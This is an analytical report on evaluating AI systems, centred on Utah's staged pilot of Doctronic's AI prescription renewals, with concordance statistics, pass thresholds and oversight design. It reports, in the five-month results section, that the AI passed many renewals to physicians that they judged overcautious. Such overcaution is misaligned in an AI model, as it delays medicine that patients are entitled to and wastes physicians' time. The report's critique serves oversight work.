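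Experiments can replace expert judgement when people can observe the result of an action. Programmers can run code on test cases, and a chemist can make a proposed compound and measure its properties. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Elasky and colleagues used a version of a programming benchmark with additional tests because the original had accepted some incorrect solutions. The pass rule should specify which conditions the tests must cover and how many tests the AI must pass. Tests also don't show whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code.

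Later outcomes can settle whether a forecast or diagnosis was right, but the organisation may have to wait years for them. They also show only what followed the decision that was made. If a patient recovers after following a chatbot's advice, nobody knows whether different advice would have led to a faster recovery. Randomly assigning patients to receive different advice can show which leads to faster recovery on average, but not which individual answers were good.

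None of these standards measures whether the AI chose a worthwhile problem. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists reach a concrete calculation late in research, after picking a question and finding a form in which it can be answered. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and tend to propose new problems that people find uninteresting. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in physics and had not fully solved any by September 2026. Physicists disagree widely about what makes a problem interesting, so testing whether an AI can choose one would again require a panel and a way to handle its disagreements. Astra's score on TheoPhysEval supports using Astra for calculations a physicist has specified, but the score is not evidence that Astra can decide which calculations are worth doing.

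## Releasing in stages: AI prescription renewals in Utah

A system that passes its test can be released in stages. Experts first check every decision before it takes effect, then every decision afterwards, and finally only a sample. Each stage supplies evidence from real patients, and each needs its own pass threshold. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions.

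State and federal laws normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Utah let an AI renew prescriptions through a "regulatory sandbox", which allows officials to waive laws for companies with promising technology. A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or passes the request to a physician. It handles about 190 drugs, but it can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

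### Three phases and no pass mark

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It covers 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
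2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement also lists what the company must measure. In phase one, this includes the share of requests the AI approves and its "physician concordance rate", or how often physicians agree with it. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. The agreement sets no pass threshold for any of these measures, so the state could move the AI to phase two with a concordance of 80%, or hold it back at 95%, without breaking the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the AI must show consistent safety before phase two, but it gives no figure either.

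Most of the evidence from before the launch was about diagnosing and treating new complaints, rather than deciding whether an old prescription was still safe. Doctronic's application cites a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Phase one therefore had to include much of the testing that a pre-release test of renewals would have covered.

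Later accounts disagree about how long phase one lasts. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, repeats the agreement's figure of 250 patients. But Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that physicians check the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of only a 10% sample.

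The difference is large because the agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 checks before issue. The state can amend the plan in writing, and it may have agreed to the stricter version before the launch. That would help explain why the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Or the state may treat 250 as a minimum, so that reaching it doesn't automatically trigger the next phase.

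Counting by class is the better rule, because a mistake with a blood thinner is more likely to kill than a mistake with a vitamin. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28. If none of those 28 had a dangerous renewal, the true rate for that class could still be as high as 10%, compared with 1.2% if there were none among all 250. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to publish the current phase of a pilot and the date of each change. They should also publish the count and the result that justified the change.

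### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months, during which Doctronic's own physicians reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases and passed them to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and called the other 31% overcautious.

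For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the request on | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the first physician agreed on 848 requests, or 85%. Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258, or 0.606, so kappa (agreement beyond chance) is (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.61. This calculation counts a request for more information as opposing renewal and "overcautious" as supporting it. A physician who only wanted a recent blood test might have renewed the prescription a day later, so the real disagreement could be smaller.

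It could also be larger. The physicians could see the AI's recommendation, which makes agreement more likely. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the physician might not have known about it either, and the two would have agreed on an unsafe renewal.

The 87 overcautious referrals took up physicians' time and made patients wait, while the 65 disputed renewals could have harmed someone if no physician had checked them. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would change the operating point, and the 91% would no longer apply. The company would need new results for the requests that only the tuned system approves.

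### Approval by either physician or by both

Doctronic publicly reports 97% agreement with human doctors. This figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first did not approve, and approved about two-thirds of them, which raised the figure from 91% to 97%.

Like discrepant resolution, this procedure can only raise agreement. Deciding each disputed case by coin toss would have produced 95.5% agreement on average. The 97% also excludes the requests that the AI declined to renew. Including them, with a single physician's verdict on each, lowers agreement under the same lenient rule to 89%.

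Under a stricter rule, a renewal would count as appropriate only if both physicians approved it. At most 91% could meet that rule, because the first physician did not approve the other 9%. To find the exact figure, a second physician would also have to review the renewals that the first approved. The second physician approved 6% of all recommended renewals after the first had not. If the first and second physicians were equally strict, the second would also have objected to roughly 6% that the first had approved, leaving about 85% approved by both.

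| Rule | AI renewals that count as appropriate |
|---|---|
| Either physician approves | 97% |
| The first physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve | About 85% (estimate) |

At a 90% pass threshold, the AI would pass under the first two rules and fail under the third. At 95%, it would pass only under the first. If the 91% came from 250 renewals, even a pass at the 90% threshold would be doubtful, because the lower confidence bound would be 87.6%.

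Checking the estimate would take little work. If a second physician reviewed a random 200 of the approved renewals and objected to 13, the estimated share approved by both physicians would be about 85%, with a range of roughly 81% to 88%. The second physician should not know what the first decided.

Approval by either physician is a fair standard for judging whether a competent doctor might have made the same decision. Requiring approval from both is safer for drugs that can do serious harm, particularly in phase three, when at least nine in ten renewals will not be seen by a physician. The state could require one approval for antihistamines and two for blood thinners, as long as it decides this before seeing the results.

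### Results up to September

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. In 13 of the renewals that physicians had reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

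Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is less than 26%, far below the 72% of the first five months. Both figures could be right if they measure different things. Some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that is not on the list, so the AI never reached a clinical decision. Because the pass rate depends on whether such requests are included, a pass rule has to specify which requests count.

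The rate of serious disagreement is also uncertain. If the 13 cases came from about 600 reviewed renewals, the rate would be 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 3.7%. The rate would be lower if physicians reviewed all the renewals the AI had recommended and there were many more than 600. At 2.2%, every 10,000 renewals would include about 220 such cases. Monthly samples of 5% to 10% would include 11 to 22 of them, and the rest would reach patients unchecked.

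Most of these cases might be harmless. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page described the risk in reported disagreements as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". But counting only the cases in which both physicians object sets a high bar for recording a problem. In the first five months, the first physician withheld approval three times as often as both physicians did.

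Doctronic also reports no adverse events. During the period when physicians had to approve every renewal, this record reflected the physicians' decisions as well as the AI's. To predict what the AI would do alone, the state needs to know which renewals the physicians stopped and what might have happened if they hadn't.

### The licensing board's objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, although Doctronic had promised in its plan to share its results with the state medical board. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician checks for side effects and new drug interactions and assesses whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment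 for years.

The state refused the next day. Officials said the pilot was already operating safely because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to examine the concordance figures with them. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

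The reply is convincing for phase one but doesn't address the later phases, in which the AI would issue renewals before any physician saw them. Concordance figures can't settle the dispute either, because it is partly about what good practice is. Physicians who see a renewal as routine will approve most of the AI's recommendations, while those who see it as a fresh assessment will keep asking for lab results. Doctronic chose and paid the physicians whose judgments produced the 91% figure. A panel from the licensing board might have produced a much lower figure from the same requests.

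In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see each patient's full health record. The AI checks a national prescription database, which shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not lab results, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any decline. Making this compulsory would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

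The memo also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the drug list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it recommended requiring current lab results, regular visits to a physician, and questions about bleeding before each renewal. By July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats.

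These changes were sensible, but the memo attributes them to public criticism by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, not to the concordance figures. The memo also says the list excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but it proposes compulsory blood tests for a diuretic that was on the list. Physicians who review one renewal at a time may never ask whether the drug should be on the list. A staged release therefore needs outside experts to review its scope as well as its individual decisions.

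### Numbers for each stage

An organisation planning a similar release can avoid much of this argument by setting the numbers in advance. In the example below, a renewal is unsafe if independent physicians would not have issued it after reviewing the case and discussing any disagreement. The rule applies to each drug class separately.

| Stage | Physicians' role | Needed to move on | Reason to step back |
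|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide every request before seeing the AI's answer | At most 3 unsafe renewals among 400 the AI would have issued | Not applicable |
| 2 | Check every renewal within a day of issue | At most 4 unsafe renewals in 1,000 | A fifth unsafe renewal |
| 3 | Check a random 10% each month | Not applicable | 5 or more unsafe renewals among 200 checked in a month |

Three unsafe renewals in 400 give an upper confidence bound of 1.9%, and four in 1,000 give 0.9%. The first limit can be looser because only the physician's decision counts in stage 1, so the AI's mistakes harm nobody. If 13 unsafe renewals in about 600 is a fair estimate for Doctronic, the expected number in 400 would be about nine, so its AI would probably not leave stage 1 under this rule.

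The sample size in stage 3 determines how quickly anyone would notice that the AI had got worse. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and the share that are unsafe rises from 1% to 3%, or from 20 patients a month to 60.

| Monthly sample | Unsafe renewals that trigger a step back | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of noticing within a month at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
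| 200 (10%) | 5 or more | 5% | 72% |

Both samples are within the range Utah's agreement allows, and either could easily miss the change for a month. A random sample would also include few renewals of rarely used but dangerous drugs, so the organisation should sample a larger share of those.

### Who reviews, and what they see

Reviewers should record their own decision before they see the AI's. This adds little work in stage 1, since a physician has to look at every request anyway. For a random subset of requests, reviewers should also speak to the patient or read the full health record, because they can't otherwise find out what the AI failed to ask.

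The reviewers should not work for the vendor, because Doctronic benefits from a high concordance figure. Its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, though the state's memo proposed that these limits not apply to renewals. Utah has begun an independent review, but Nonalgorithmic reports that it relies on ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page, the state's roster of reviewers is open to any healthcare profession. For this task, the state should choose reviewers qualified to prescribe the drugs in question.

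Two reviewers should independently judge a random sample of all requests, including those on which the AI and the first physician agreed. This would show how often physicians disagree with one another, which the five-month results do not. It would also let the state calculate agreement under any of the three rules.

### Stepping back and changing the threshold

Utah's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it doesn't specify what results would return the AI to an earlier phase. If officials can only cancel a popular service or leave it alone, they may wait too long to act. A smaller step, such as once again requiring review before renewals for one class of drug are issued, is easier to take promptly. One confirmed renewal that puts a patient in serious danger should be enough to trigger that step.

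A new model, a different operating point or an additional drug should also return the affected renewals to stage 1. In TechTarget's report, the Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. New tasks need an entirely new test. In October Utah announced outside evaluators and further pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One pilot lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must still review every case. Such review is the right starting point, because good results on renewals are weak evidence that an AI can choose a treatment.

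The threshold may need to change as evidence accumulates. If follow-up showed that patients the AI turned away often ran out of medicine, a higher rate of disputed renewals might be worth accepting. If a few disputed renewals led to hospital admissions, the limit should be stricter. Either change should apply only to future results, so nobody can lower the threshold to pass a system that has just failed.

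### A fresh human baseline

In its memo, the state defends the pilot partly by comparing it with ordinary care. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill without seeing a health record, and busy clinics often approve renewals after only a brief look. The comparison is reasonable, but the state concedes that there is limited precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals, that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a full record matters most for long-term illness. Utah could measure the baseline directly by mixing several hundred ordinary renewals by local physicians with the AI's and giving them all to the same blind reviewers. If reviewers objected to 5% of the physicians' renewals and 3% of the AI's, that would support the AI much more strongly than any concordance figure could.

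That baseline would not stay valid for long. Physicians who see hundreds of sound recommendations may start to approve them without much thought. Suppose they agree with the AI on 85% of the requests they check properly, but then stop checking 40% of requests and accept the AI's answer on those. Agreement would rise to 91% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85), although the AI had not improved. Physicians may also gradually adopt the AI's standards, or lose practice at taking a medication history themselves.

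The organisation should therefore repeat the comparison regularly, for example once a year, with some physicians who don't use the system. It can also add invented requests with a known danger to the reviewers' queue, such as one from a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, and remove them before they reach a pharmacy. If reviewers start to miss these, rising agreement is a reason to check the reviewers before giving the AI more independence.
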